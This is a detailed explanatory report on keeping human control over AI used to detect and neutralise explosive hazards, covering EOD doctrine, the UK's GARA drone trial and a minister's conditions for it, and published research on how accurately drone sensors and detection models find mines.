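# Human control of military AI that identifies and neutralises explosive hazards

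## What has to be decided when a mine or bomb is found, and where does AI come in?

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the specialist work of finding, identifying, neutralising and removing explosive ordnance. Explosive ordnance means any munition that contains explosives: mines, shells, bombs, improvised devices, and submunitions, the small bomblets that a larger weapon scatters. An item is an explosive hazard if it endangers people or blocks movement, and a suspected item counts as one until someone shows it is harmless. Army Recognition's *British Army Tests AI Drone for Landmine Detection* (2026) cites an assessment by the World Bank, the United Nations, the European Union and the Ukrainian government that 138,503 square kilometres of Ukrainian land were at risk of contamination in December 2024. All of this land, an area larger than England, still needed to be surveyed.

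Searching on foot is slow and takes people close to the explosives. Armies and navies are therefore testing AI that looks for munitions in data from drones and other uncrewed vehicles, as in Britain's GARA (Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance) project. How much of the work such software could take over depends on what decisions people make along the way, and which people make them.

### From search to safe ground

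NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Explosive Ordnance Disposal Support to Operations* (2023) defines EOD as nine activities, from detection to final disposal. Seven stages are enough to trace the decisions: search, detection, location, identification, choice of action, neutralisation, and confirmation that the ground is safe.

A search begins when a commander decides, with advice from intelligence, engineer and EOD officers, which roads, fields or landing sites matter and which of them probably hold munitions. NATO treats military search as a separate skill that EOD teams support, so the searchers and the disposal specialists may come from different units.

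The person who finds an item is often not a specialist. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Explosive Ordnance*, a March 2024 manual from the centre that writes common procedures for the US services, gives every unit the same drill: confirm the item from a distance, clear people away, cordon the area, check for further devices, and control who goes in. The finder decides only whether the object might be ordnance, and ALSSA tells troops never to compromise safety to get a firm identification.

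The next step is a report that gives a map reference accurate to about ten metres, describes the object by how it seems to have arrived (for example, dropped, fired, placed or thrown) and recommends a priority, from "immediate" down to "no threat". Each commander in the chain is responsible for setting the right priority. The priority reflects only the effect on the mission, so a "minor" item in an empty field can be as deadly as an "immediate" one beside a runway.

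EOD technicians are responsible for identification, which the U.S. Marine Corps' *Explosive Ordnance Disposal* (2026) splits into two judgements. The first is the munition's type, which covers its function, country of origin and name. The second is its condition, which covers whether it is armed, how its fuze works, and what other hazards come with it. Two shells of the same model can be in different conditions, so a technician who has named a munition correctly still needs to assess its condition.

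Authority over the choice of action is divided. The incident commander runs the cordon, while the EOD team leader has authority over everything to do with explosives inside the cordon's inner ring and advises the commander on the options and their risks. NATO also wants the authority that sends a team to a task to be separate from the team that carries it out. ALSSA rates going round the item as the safest option for people and equipment. Other options include shielding whatever is nearby, making the item safe, removing it, or destroying it where it lies. The commander's priority also affects how much danger the team accepts. The team normally lets a safe waiting period pass before it starts work on an "indirect" threat, but it starts at once on an "immediate" one.

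Neutralising a hazard, in the broad sense, means stopping it from working as intended by destroying it, disrupting it or making it safe. Under American rules, only EOD units may make a munition safe by interrupting or separating its working parts. Some combat engineers with extra training may destroy certain items in place, but only types they are trained and authorised to destroy. How an object is identified therefore also determines who may neutralise it.

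A bomb disposal robot can keep the specialist away from the munition while leaving the decisions to them. *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, from the Ministry of Defence's procurement body, DE&S, describes a £32 million purchase of 50 such robots. The operator works from a safe distance, using cameras and controls that give a sense of touch.

In the last step, confirmation, the EOD team leader advises the incident commander when to lift the cordon. Caution is still needed because, in mine warfare, the U.S. Marine Corps counts a mine as neutralised once it can no longer fire, even though it may still be dangerous to handle. NATO's definition of clearance refers only to "reduced risk" for a military operation, so a commander who reopens a road accepts the remaining risk.

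### Clearance and breaching

All of this assumes that technicians have time, and in deliberate clearance they usually have some. The U.S. Marine Corps describes surface area clearance as planned work that makes an area safer to cross and occupy. Technicians locate each item, identify it and judge its condition before they remove it. Humanitarian clearance follows much the same steps after the fighting has stopped. The international mine action standards, which GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* quotes, list detection, identification, evaluation, making safe, recovery and disposal.

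Breaching means forcing a lane through a minefield or other obstacle so that troops can attack through it, usually under fire. In American doctrine it is mainly a job for combat engineers. *JP 3-15*, the US joint doctrine on barriers, obstacles and mines, places breaching under "neutralize", which comes after attempts to predict, detect, prevent and avoid. The attackers suppress the defenders, hide the lane with smoke, secure the site, open the lane and assault through it. To open the lane, engineers fire explosive line charges across the field or push through with ploughs and rollers, without identifying the model of each mine. They then "proof" the lane, which means checking that no live mines remain in it.

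Proofing matters because the fast methods leave mines behind. *Blocked and Bloodied* (Bajc, 2025), a US Army officer's study of Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, cites a US Marine Corps study of line charges in the 1991 Gulf War. The charges had a 60% detonation rate and left about a quarter of the mines intact. Russian forces have made the task harder by increasing the standard depth of their minefields from 120 metres to 500. Bajc estimates that one lane through 500 metres takes six American line charges.

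Delay can also be dangerous. At Novodarivka in June 2023, a Ukrainian company tried to open a single lane. Wheeled vehicles bogged down, the lane was too narrow for others to pass them, and two Russian tanks opened fire from 800 metres. The company lost every vehicle. An engineer there cannot wait for a specialist to study a doubtful object, whereas a team on a closed training area can return the next day with a better sensor. The same AI tool may therefore suit one job and fail in the other, even if it is equally accurate in both.

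In a breach, the natural time to use AI is before the attack. Army Recognition outlines a sequence for the British Army in which a drone detects, classifies and marks the hazards, and the force then avoids them, neutralises them or ploughs through. The force would plough with either the crewed TROJAN vehicle or WEEVIL, a remote-controlled mine plough that one operator can drive from miles away.

### Five jobs for software

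AI could enter this sequence at five points, and they differ a good deal in what they hand over to the machine.

AI's most limited job is to pick out objects in sensor data. A drone flies over a field with a camera, a thermal imager, a magnetometer or ground-penetrating radar, and software maps the spots that resemble the munitions in its training data. Somebody still has to decide whether each spot is a hazard.

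Identifying the type of munition also helps determine the safe distance, the choice of method and, under the American rules, who may act.

The next decision is which suspect points to deal with first. Army Recognition expects drone surveys to let an EOD regiment rank these points and save its specialists for confirmation and neutralisation. Software that does the ranking in effect makes part of the commander's decision about priority, because with two teams and two hundred points, those at the bottom of the list may wait for days.

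Software could also propose an action, for instance by matching a munition type to a recommended cordon and a standard procedure. It could steer the drone, ground robot or vessel too. This platform control need not involve any judgement about munitions, since a drone can fly a search pattern by itself without being able to recognise a mine.

ALSSA's manual includes a short scenario by a Marine Corps EOD officer. In it, uncrewed systems use AI to detect, locate and identify munitions, then pass the information to intelligence cells, and the AI has no further role.

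Stopping at identification makes sense, because identifying an object and firing at it are separate decisions. Even if software correctly labels an object as an anti-tank mine, the EOD team leader still needs to know its condition, whether everyone has left the danger area, and what a detonation would do to the bridge or houses next to it. Intelligence staff may want the mine intact, since NATO's principles of EOD include the technical study of munitions that nobody has seen before. The commander may prefer to send the convoy by another road. An engineer could choose to build a machine that fires a disposal munition (a charge or disruptor for neutralising hazards) whenever the classifier's score passes some threshold, but accurate classification does not require this.

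### In, on and out of the loop

In the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Professor Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow offered a way to separate these functions. She described a weapon system as a machine with sensors, which take in data about the physical world, and actuators, which act on it. Control comes between the two, and consists of working out what situation the machine is in and deciding what to do. In EOD, the sensors are the cameras and radars, and the actuators include the drone's motors, the robot's arm and the mechanism that sets off a disposal munition.

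Calder then asked where in the system the human agency is and where the AI is. Calder worried very little about AI that runs the air conditioning, but was concerned about AI that controls the firing of a weapon.

The usual vocabulary for the human part speaks of a loop. Calder described a human in the loop as someone who can start or stop the machine's actions, and a human on the loop as someone who oversees the whole system without deciding on particular events. For explosives a tighter wording helps, because on Calder's a stop button might be enough to put a person "in" the loop:

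- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot take a given step until a person decides that it should.
- **Human on the loop:** the system takes the step by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system takes the step by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it.

Calder did not define the third term. At the same hearing, Professor Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton described how programmers can set a machine to ask permission before it acts, to act and then report, or to do everything without telling anyone. These settings roughly match the three terms, but the second puts a person on the loop only if the report arrives in time for them to intervene.

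These terms describe a single step, so applying them to a whole machine is misleading. One drone might fly its route with a person on the loop, mark suspicious objects with nobody checking until it lands, and release a charge only when a person decides it should. Calling that drone "human in the loop" would accurately describe only the release of the charge.

How useful supervision is also depends on the step. A supervisor who sees a survey drone drifting off course has time to call it back, but can prevent a mistaken detonation only by noticing the mistake before the machine fires. Ramchurn told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that it is irresponsible to make people decide alongside machines that work in fractions of a second. Deliberate clearance seldom requires that speed, so the usual military argument for taking the person out of the loop is weak there, though it is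 stronger in a breach.

At the hearing, Dr Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research described "prior control", which does not fit neatly into these categories. A person gives the machine instructions in advance for every event they can foresee, and the machine then carries out those instructions alone. For example, an officer might authorise a robot to destroy any mine of one named type inside a marked area. The officer has made a decision about a class of objects before anyone has seen the particular mine. Under the definitions above, the person is out of the loop for each detonation unless somebody is watching and can stop it.

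### Three ways to be wrong

A miss is a real explosive hazard that the system or its operator fails to report, so people move onto ground where a live munition remains. After the first failure at Novodarivka, the Ukrainians sent in a second company. In its hurry it neither proofed its lane nor kept to it, and according to Bajc every vehicle was immobilised. AI was not to blame for that, but vehicles that follow a drone's map face the same danger if the drone has missed a mine. Bajc also reports that Ukrainian drone operators could use optical or thermal cameras to find some surface mines, but could not identify buried, stacked or non-metallic ones.

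A false alarm occurs when the system or operator reports a harmless object or patch of ground as a hazard. A sample report from ALSSA describes a suspected artillery shell, wrapped in wires and tape, one metre from a main supply route. The unit has halted traffic, set up a perimeter and asked for an immediate response. If the object turns out to be scrap, the road will still have been closed until the team arrived and checked it. Because an immediate incident takes priority over all others, the response to a real munition elsewhere may also have been delayed.

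A wrong identification occurs when the system finds a real munition but gives it the wrong name. This can lead to the wrong safe distance, which depends on an accurate estimate of how much explosive the munition contains. Under ALSSA's rule of thumb, half of a munition's weight is explosive, so a 500-pound bomb contains about 250 pounds and requires a safe distance of about 640 metres. An item with 50 pounds of explosive requires 375 metres. A team that mistook the bomb for the smaller item would let people stand more than 250 metres too close. Even a correct label can mislead, because some training and practice rounds contain explosives. If a trial measures only whether the system found each object, the misidentified bomb would count as a success.

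Detection software typically gives each spot a score, and someone sets the threshold above which it raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer mines but raises more false alarms, sending teams out to check objects such as tin cans. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. In deliberate clearance, a commander can usually accept the extra false alarms. Under fire, each halt also carries risk, so the right threshold is much harder to determine.

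## What has the UK required of its GARA project?

On 20 April 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that GARA works under three conditions. Trained people keep control of decisions about identifying and neutralising hazards. The AI is separate from platform control and from the disposal munitions. The system goes through testing and trials by the service personnel who would operate it. How much these conditions restrict GARA depends on the kind of system the Army wants, and in 2023 it wanted a highly autonomous one.

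### Before the trial

By then, British scientists had spent some years testing sensors on small drones with their NATO allies. A NATO research group called SCI-321 held trials in Spain in 2021 and at Suffield, Canada, from 12 to 15 June 2023. Defence Stories' *Remote Threat Detection* (2023), an official Canadian account, describes the Suffield trial, where eight teams from eight countries, including the UK, searched areas containing unexploded ordnance and scatterable mines, many kilometres of convoy route, and structures too high to search easily from the ground. They used ordinary and thermal cameras, ground-penetrating radar, laser scanners and sensors that detect electronics. The organisers also expected the prairie wind and rain to show the drones' limits.

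The UK system "performed well", according to a Ministry of Defence release that ASDNews reprinted as *UK Research Into Mine Detecting Drones Could Change Land Warfare* (2023). The ministry gave no figures. It planned to use the results to choose the next stages of research, which would feed into equipment programmes such as GARA "over the next decade".

GARA was already under way. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, bought a drone platform and sensors for the project in December 2022 for £54,593, according to a contract notice (Dstl, 2023). Besides detection, the project covered neutralising explosive devices. Army Technology's *UK Dstl adopts UAV mounted sensor concept for mine clearance* quotes a November 2022 Dstl report on research for GARA into doing this electromagnetically, from far enough away to protect the troops.

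Dstl set out the whole idea on 19 October 2023, in a call for proposals on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site. Three days after the ministry had spoken of a decade, Dstl described an "urgent need" to deal with mines and improvised explosive devices "at pace". It envisaged small autonomous ground and air vehicles carrying a number of sensors and "effectors", the parts that act on the hazard, such as disposal munitions. Machine learning and data fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, would support the vehicles, and other software would assign their tasks and manage their communications. Dstl expected such a system to work fast and in large numbers while needing fewer people and less mental effort from each.

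Dstl offered a modest budget of up to £300,000, which several bidders might share, for work between 2 January and 29 March 2024. It was most interested in sensors, neutralisation and ways to reduce the operator's mental load. Bidders had to explain how mature their technology was, what development it still needed and how it would fit into the larger system. Dstl was surveying what might be possible. It replaced the notice with a newer version two weeks later. The October text does not mention who or what would decide to use an effector.

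In an internal purchase request dated 17 September 2025, Dstl staff described GARA's computer vision software as "well established". They asked for Parrot Anafi UKR drones and spare propellers costing £70,128 including VAT, in an order that also covered another research project. They wanted to buy from a single supplier because, they wrote, this was the only commercially available drone that could fly in the operational environment and was compatible with GARA's computer vision software and mapping function.

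Dstl therefore chose the drone to suit the recognition software, which suggests that the software is a separate product that could be used on another aircraft. This only weakly supports Pollard's later statement about separation, because two products from different makers can still send each other commands.

### The November 2025 trial

The request gave a delivery date of 30 September, a few weeks before the project's best-known event, a trial that Dstl led for the British Army with 33 Engineer Regiment, which specialises in EOD and search. The trial took place at the regiment's base in Essex, which Forces News' *British Army trials AI drones to spot explosives* identifies as Carver Barracks. Dstl announced the trial on 2 April 2026 in *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, which does not give its date. Pollard later gave the date as November 2025. New Atlas'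 *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer* puts the tests in 2026, but the minister's date is the better one to use.

The trial lasted several weeks. The team placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions across varied terrain. Small drones flew over them and relayed sensor data to Army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the munitions.

In this description, the operators use the AI, although the headline refers to drones using it. Dstl mentions software that picks out and identifies objects, but not software that ranks the finds, proposes what to do about them or steers the drones. A second official version, the Ministry of Defence's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*, adds that the technology allows experts to dispose of munitions safely, but its account of the trial also covers only locating and identifying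 replicas. On the public record, nobody tested the step from identification to neutralisation, where two of Pollard's three conditions matter most.

Dstl called the trial a success but did not publish the system's detection rate, its false alarm rate, or how often it misidentified the hazards it detected. Dstl said that bomb disposal experts could work faster, but did not say how long the search took or compare it with a conventional search. It also did not report the area searched, so even a count of false alarms would be hard to interpret.

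A detection rate from this trial would in any case have been approximate, because dozens of objects make a small sample. If there were 50 replicas and the system found 40, the measured rate would be 80%, but by standard statistical methods the true rate could be anywhere between about 67% and 89%. The system could therefore miss anywhere from about one munition in nine to one in three.

The difficulty of the test also depends on the ground and the sensors. Army Recognition points out that the official description does not name the sensors, and that finding buried mines is not simply a matter of using cameras. New Atlas lists optical and thermal cameras and magnetometers, which respond to metal objects, but neither official release confirms this list or gives the number of replicas that were buried. Plastic mines under soil and painted shells on short grass would both fit the phrase "varied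 terrain", but they would be very different tests.

Dstl did report one technical result, that its team could quickly retrain the AI models to recognise new types of threat and cope with new environments. This would be useful in a war where munitions keep changing. But Dstl did not say how long the retraining took, or whether a retrained model still recognised older munitions as well as before.

### The answer to Parliament

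The press release led to two parliamentary questions on 10 April 2026, numbered 126278 and 126279. One was how the ministry was making sure that the AI met "robust standards of safety and reliability", and the other was how long it would take to buy the drones and deploy them at scale. Pollard gave both the same answer ten days later. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, has the text as *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026).

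Pollard first said that the department was "taking steps" to meet robust standards of safety and reliability, repeating the wording of the question. He gave no figure for safety or reliability, so his statement could cover a system that missed one mine in ten or one in a thousand.

He then said that GARA "mandates" a human-in-the-loop approach in which trained personnel "retain control over decisions" about identification and neutralisation. Strictly, human in the loop means that a person must decide before each step. Retaining control over decisions is looser and could include prior control, where an officer approves a whole class of detonations in advance. Pollard probably meant the strict version, since most people would understand "human in the loop" that way. But he did not define the term, and a contractor who wanted a more autonomous system could argue for the looser reading.

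Pollard did not say who counts as trained. EOD technicians, search specialists, combat engineers and drone pilots all have training, but in different things, and only EOD technicians have the full set of skills to judge a munition's condition. This mattered little in November, when the operators worked with a specialist regiment, but it will matter if the equipment is used more widely. Dstl says it wants a capability that can go "directly into soldiers' hands", and most soldiers are not EOD technicians. Pollard also did not say whether the training must cover the software itself, including the kinds of object it tends to miss.

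The condition covers identification and neutralisation but not the stages before and after them. The most important omission is detection. If the software fails to mark a mine and nobody looks through the raw images, no person will make a decision about that mine. Trained personnel could control every identification they are shown, and a convoy could still drive over a mine the software missed. Much therefore depends on who sets the alert threshold and whether anyone checks the ground that the software has passed as clear. Pollard addressed neither question, and he did not mention the final confirmation that an area is safe.

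### Separation and testing

The next condition is that "AI-enabled functions are separated from platform control and explosive ordnance disposal munitions". Under this condition, the software that recognises a mine could neither fly the drone towards it nor set off a charge, so the machine could not fire on the classifier's score alone.

Pollard did not explain what separation means technically. It could mean separate computers with no connection between them, a single computer whose software blocks certain commands, or a rule that operators must follow. A fault, a software update or a hurried operator could defeat some of these much more easily than others.

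Some cases are borderline. Suppose the software marks a suspected mine on a map, and an operator taps the mark to send a ground robot there. A person has given the order, but the robot is driving to coordinates from the AI and will go to the wrong place if they are wrong. It is unclear whether Pollard would call those functions separated. The phrase "AI-enabled functions" is also vague. Modern commercial drones hold their position and follow a route by themselves, and Pollard did not say whether such flight software counts as AI.

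The last condition is that the systems are "subject to testing and user trials" in line with the ministry's safety, legal and ethical standards. Pollard did not name any of the standards, say who decides whether a system has met them, or say whether anyone outside the ministry will see the results.

Pollard also mentioned testing and user trials together without saying which must come first. The order mattered little for the November trial, because nobody gets hurt when software misses a replica, and soldiers who handle a prototype early can point out faults that engineers would not notice. With live munitions the order affects safety, because a soldier may walk where the software has found nothing. His wording does not require laboratory tests before any trial with live munitions, though it would allow such a rule.

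In the second paragraph, Pollard said that using commercial drones and sensors could shorten delivery times "if requirements and funding were agreed". So in April 2026 the ministry had not yet agreed the formal requirements for a system that it would buy. Pollard may have meant only details such as range, weight and numbers. Even so, the three conditions he described apply to a capability that Dstl is still developing. Whoever buys the finished equipment will have to write them into a new specification, and Pollard did not promise that this would happen.

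### Does the 2026 answer contradict the 2023 vision?

In 2023 Dstl wanted autonomous vehicles carrying effectors, but in 2026 the minister promised human control and a barrier between the AI and the vehicle. Whether the two texts conflict depends largely on what was supposed to be autonomous.

Dstl applied the word to the vehicles. A ground robot that drives itself to a suspected mine, then waits for a person to identify the object and order the charge, would satisfy both the October 2023 call and Pollard's condition on decisions. Dstl did not ask for software that decides by itself to destroy something. The call did not cover that decision, but the 2026 answer does.

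The barrier between AI and platform control is harder to reconcile with the earlier plan. In 2023, Dstl said that the system needed to task autonomous platforms as well as fuse and interpret data. An obvious use would be for the software to respond when one drone spots a doubtful object by sending another, with a different sensor, to take a closer look. That would save time and might well catch errors, and it need not involve a munition. But recognition software would then be directing a vehicle, which Pollard's wording appears to forbid unless an operator approves each move. Read strictly, the 2026 condition rules out some of what Dstl wanted. It could also be read more narrowly, as barring only a direct link between the recognition software and the flight controls, in which case a separate planning program could still pass on the request. Pollard did not indicate which he meant.

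Speed is the other source of tension. Dstl wanted to cover ground quickly with many machines and few people, but requiring a person to decide about each object limits the speed of the whole system. If a survey finds 200 suspect points and a technician spends three minutes on each, identification alone would take ten hours. More drones would not shorten that time and would probably lengthen the queue. Such a delay may be acceptable in planned clearance but not in a breach, and "at pace" in the 2023 call suggests that Dstl also had urgent tasks in mind. The two texts are compatible in principle, but the system Pollard described would probably be slower than the one Dstl first imagined, and the most urgent missions would create pressure to loosen the conditions.

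### No programme to buy it

Pollard said there was "currently no formal programme of record" (an approved project with its own budget line) to buy the capability and deploy it at scale across the forces, and so no definitive estimate of when that might happen, according to the copy of his second reply on Parallel Parliament. Forces News had gone further, reporting that the drones were "expected to be rolled out". The April press release also mentioned a doubling of spending on autonomous platforms, from £2 billion to £4 billion over the parliament, but did not say that any of the money was for GARA.

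Dstl promised further trials during 2026 to develop the technology and guide a purchase. As of early December, there appears to be no public result from such a trial and no new GARA tender or ministerial answer. Trials may have taken place anyway, since the ministry took more than four months to announce the one in November 2025.

The ministers in charge have since changed. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that over the summer Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the post of defence secretary changed hands twice, and the government published its long-delayed Defence Investment Plan. A written answer gives a department's position on the day and does not oblige later ministers to keep the same conditions.

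The UK has moved ahead with other equipment. On 16 September, the Ministry of Defence announced in *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) that British soldiers would receive new surveillance drones. Its procurement body, Defence Equipment and Support, has also published an early notice of a possible bomb disposal contract, *Explosive Ordnance Disposal and Search Supportability Framework* (2026). According to the tender site Stotles, the contract would cover the purchase and upkeep of tools already in service, including firing devices and mine-marking equipment. An experimental system like GARA would not obviously qualify.

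## How reliably can AI find and identify explosive ordnance?

Dstl has published no accuracy figures for GARA, so the best evidence of what such software can do comes from research on similar systems. Detection rates depend heavily on the ground. In a July 2026 test of 35 detection models, most found around 80% of the surface mines in photographs from the country where their training images were taken. In photographs from another country, the best model found about two-thirds and most found fewer than 40%. Buried plastic mines are even harder to detect, because most sensors pick up little or nothing from them.

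### From the sensor to the map

A drone searching for scatterable plastic mines, which are about the size of a mobile phone, needs to fly at 10 or 20 metres, according to Binghamton University's account of Karwandyar's master's thesis. Suppose the drone's camera photographs a strip 30 metres wide in an image 4,000 pixels across. Each pixel covers 7.5 millimetres, so a mine 12 centimetres long takes up 16 pixels. From five times the height, it would take up about three, too few to tell it from a stone.

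Many detection models accept images only 640 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photograph to that width would reduce the mine to two or three pixels, so software commonly cuts the photograph into tiles and runs the model on each one.

The model learned from thousands of images in which people had drawn a box around each mine and labelled its type. On a new image tile, it draws its own boxes and gives each one a label and a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the object is a mine, so engineers have to compare scores with known results from similar ground to turn them into probabilities.

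The software then discards every box that scores below the threshold. It merges boxes that show the same object in overlapping photographs, calculates the object's location from the drone's position, height and camera angle, and marks it on the operator's map. An error in the drone's position puts the mark in the wrong place, even if the model identified the object correctly.

A blank patch on the map can mean that the software examined the ground and found nothing, or that a bush hid the ground from the camera. A good map would show which is which. *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, Baur's 2025 doctoral thesis, offers a way to do this, using vegetation height measured from the air to estimate what share of surface munitions a detection model will find in each area. A survey team could use these estimates to choose the best season to fly, or to mark the places where a blank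 result is weak evidence that the ground is clear.

Other sensors produce signals instead of photographs. A magnetometer records the strength of the magnetic field along the flight path, and ground-penetrating radar produces an image of a vertical slice of the soil, in which a buried object appears as a curved echo. A model can score these signals much as it scores photographs, and the threshold and the map work the same way.

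Some designs use several sensors in turn. *A multi-robot system for the detection of explosive devices* (Hasselmann, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) describes a European project in which small drones first search quickly with ordinary cameras. A larger drone follows with radar and infrared, while small ground robots use metal detectors to check the spots most likely to hold explosives. A heavier robot then examines those spots with X-rays and a spectrometer, which identifies chemicals from scattered laser light. The command centre combines all the readings into a heat map of possible threats. The paper gives no detection results.

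### Why buried plastic is hard to find

An ordinary camera records light from the surface, so a thin layer of soil is enough to hide a mine. A thermal camera can sometimes detect a buried mine because the mine and the soil around it warm and cool at different speeds, but the contrast disappears whenever they reach the same temperature. *AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025), which presents a public set of 12,078 labelled images of 21 mine types, lists time of day, soil and season among the factors that change how useful thermal and ordinary images are.

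Magnetometers detect distortions in the Earth's magnetic field caused by iron and steel. The distortion weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a drone that doubles its distance from a mine receives about an eighth of the signal. Metal detectors create small electric currents in nearby metal and also respond to metals other than iron. Both have trouble with plastic mines, which may contain almost no metal.

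Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil and records an echo wherever the material changes. A plastic mine can produce an echo, but so can a stone, a root or a pocket of wet soil. When the radar is on a drone, much of the signal bounces off the surface or spreads out before it reaches the mine.

Tests at a field in Pawnee, Oklahoma, show how large these differences are. Researchers planted 143 munitions of various types there, and several universities and companies surveyed the field with nine kinds of sensor between June 2023 and June 2024. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Ordinary drone photographs showed 94.8% of the items on the surface. Handheld metal detectors and magnetometers found more than 95% of the buried items containing iron or steel, but less than 10% of the buried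 plastic ones. Radar was the only method that found buried plastic, and it found 55.6% of these items from a cart and 18.2% from a drone.

These figures compare sensors and do not measure how well an AI model reads their data. They still matter for AI because a model cannot detect a mine that left no trace in the data. Better software might distinguish more mines from stones and roots in radar data, but it cannot find a mine in a camera image if the mine is under ten centimetres of soil.

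The Oklahoma results also show a gap between finding an object and identifying it. The photographs showed nearly all the surface items, but only 45.4% were clear enough for Baur and colleagues to class as uniquely identifiable. A correct mark on the map may therefore still leave the technician to find out what the object is.

Combining sensors can help if they fail for different reasons. *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, a Norwegian defence research paper, recommends using several statistically independent tools one after another on the same ground. If two sensors each miss 10% of mines, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. Radar and a magnetometer are a better pair than an ordinary camera and a thermal camera on the same drone, since a thick bush blocks both cameras. In *Automated Airborne Ordnance Detection Via Data Fusion*, Kuru, Ansell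 and colleagues put radar and a magnetometer on a drone and tested the complete system in a UK minefield, after testing the sensors separately in Latvia, Croatia and Cambodia. They report "high accuracy" and fewer false alarms, but their slides give no figures for either.

### Three measures of error

Researchers describe a detector's errors with three ratios:

- The detection rate is the number of real hazards the system reports, divided by the number present. Computer scientists call it recall.
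- The false alarm rate is the number of harmless places the system reports, divided by the number of harmless places it searched.
- Precision is the number of correct reports, divided by all reports.

Because mines are rare, a detector with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can still have poor precision, meaning that few of its alarms are real mines. Suppose a survey produces 100,000 image tiles, ten of which contain a mine, and the detector finds 95% of mines and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty tiles. On average, it will mark 9.5 of the ten tiles with mines and about 100 of the 99,990 empty ones, so only about 9% of its marks will lead to a mine.

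Overall accuracy is even less informative. This detector classifies 99.9% of the tiles correctly, but a program that never reported anything would be right for 99.99%.

Now suppose researchers test the same detector on 1,000 tiles, half of which contain a mine. It would find 475 mines and raise, on average, half a false alarm, so its precision would be 99.9%. Only the proportion of tiles with mines has changed. Precision measured in a test crowded with mines therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms to expect in a real field.

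The number of false alarms per hectare is more useful for planning. If each tile in the first example covers four square metres, the survey covers 40 hectares, with an average of 2.5 false alarms per hectare. Checking 110 marked spots is far less work than searching 40 hectares on foot. But this saves work only if someone is willing to leave the rest of the land unsearched, with an average of 0.5 mines still in it.

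### Tests on unfamiliar ground

In the July 2026 test, reported in *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detection models from nine families to find two small anti-personnel mines, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish". The images were ordinary colour photographs from a ground robot, with dummy mines lying on the surface. All the training images came from Italy, where the ground was grass and gravel. They then tested the models on 3,743 other Italian images and 4,436 images from the United States. The American images had different vegetation, slopes and camera angles, and some of the mines were partly hidden or differed in size and colour.

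Every model did worse on the American images, but some lost much more than others. These five show the range:

| Model | Detection rate, Italy | Detection rate, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| YOLO11-Large | 84.3% | 43.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 75.0% | 59.9% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
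| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

An army that chose its model on the Italian results would probably have picked YOLOv12-Small, which had the highest detection rate there and ran 18 times as fast as RF-DETR-Large. In the United States, however, YOLOv12-Small missed six in ten mines. D-FINE-XLarge missed nearly two-thirds of the mines there, but an operator who checked its detections would come to trust it because almost all of them were correct.

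The 67.5% for RF-DETR-Large depends on the threshold used. Lekhak and colleagues set each model's threshold to give the best balance between detection rate and precision on Italian images. With a lower threshold, the model would have found more of the American mines but raised more false alarms. They recommend that anyone using such a model in the field choose the threshold according to the risk and count the false alarms per surveyed area.

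In other ways the test was easier than a real survey. All the mines were on the surface and at least partly visible. About 81% of the American images contained a mine, which makes precision higher than it would be in a field with few mines. The 3,856 American targets are labelled appearances in video frames from only ten sets of footage, so the same object can count many times.

An earlier drone test shows a similar drop. Lekhak and colleagues report that a team led by Baur used 183 image crops to train a model to find PFM-1 mines. The model was 99.3% accurate on a test set that the team had only partly withheld from training, but 71.5% accurate on one it had withheld completely. A figure above 95% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the test images came from. Even *AMLID*, which covers four flight heights and two seasons, has no separate test location, so a high score on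 it would not show how a model performs elsewhere.

Mistakes in the test data can also distort the results, so a poor published score can reflect bad labelling rather than a bad detector. The original version of the SULAND images had missing and misplaced bounding boxes, and the labels for the two mine types were swapped in the American part. Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels by hand and scored the same detections against both versions. On a standard measure that combines precision and detection rate, five models averaged 87.5% on the Italian test images with the corrected labels and 43.0% with the old ones.

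None of this tests identification in the full sense EOD technicians use. The SULAND models choose between two labels, and they sometimes confused the two on the American images. They have no label for a third type of mine, so they would either miss it or mislabel it. They also do not assess a munition's condition.

### How many targets a test needs

A system that finds all 50 munitions in a trial has a measured detection rate of 100%, but its true rate could be a good deal lower. If the system misses a proportion *p* of all munitions, the chance of no misses among *n* targets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For 50 targets, that rate is 5.8%, or about one munition in 17. Dividing three by the number of targets gives an approximate answer.

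Demonstrating a detection rate of at least 99.6%, or a miss rate of no more than 0.4%, requires testing a system on about 750 targets without a single miss. If the system misses one, the number needed rises to nearly 1,200. The Oklahoma field has an unusually large number of items, but detecting all 143 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2%.

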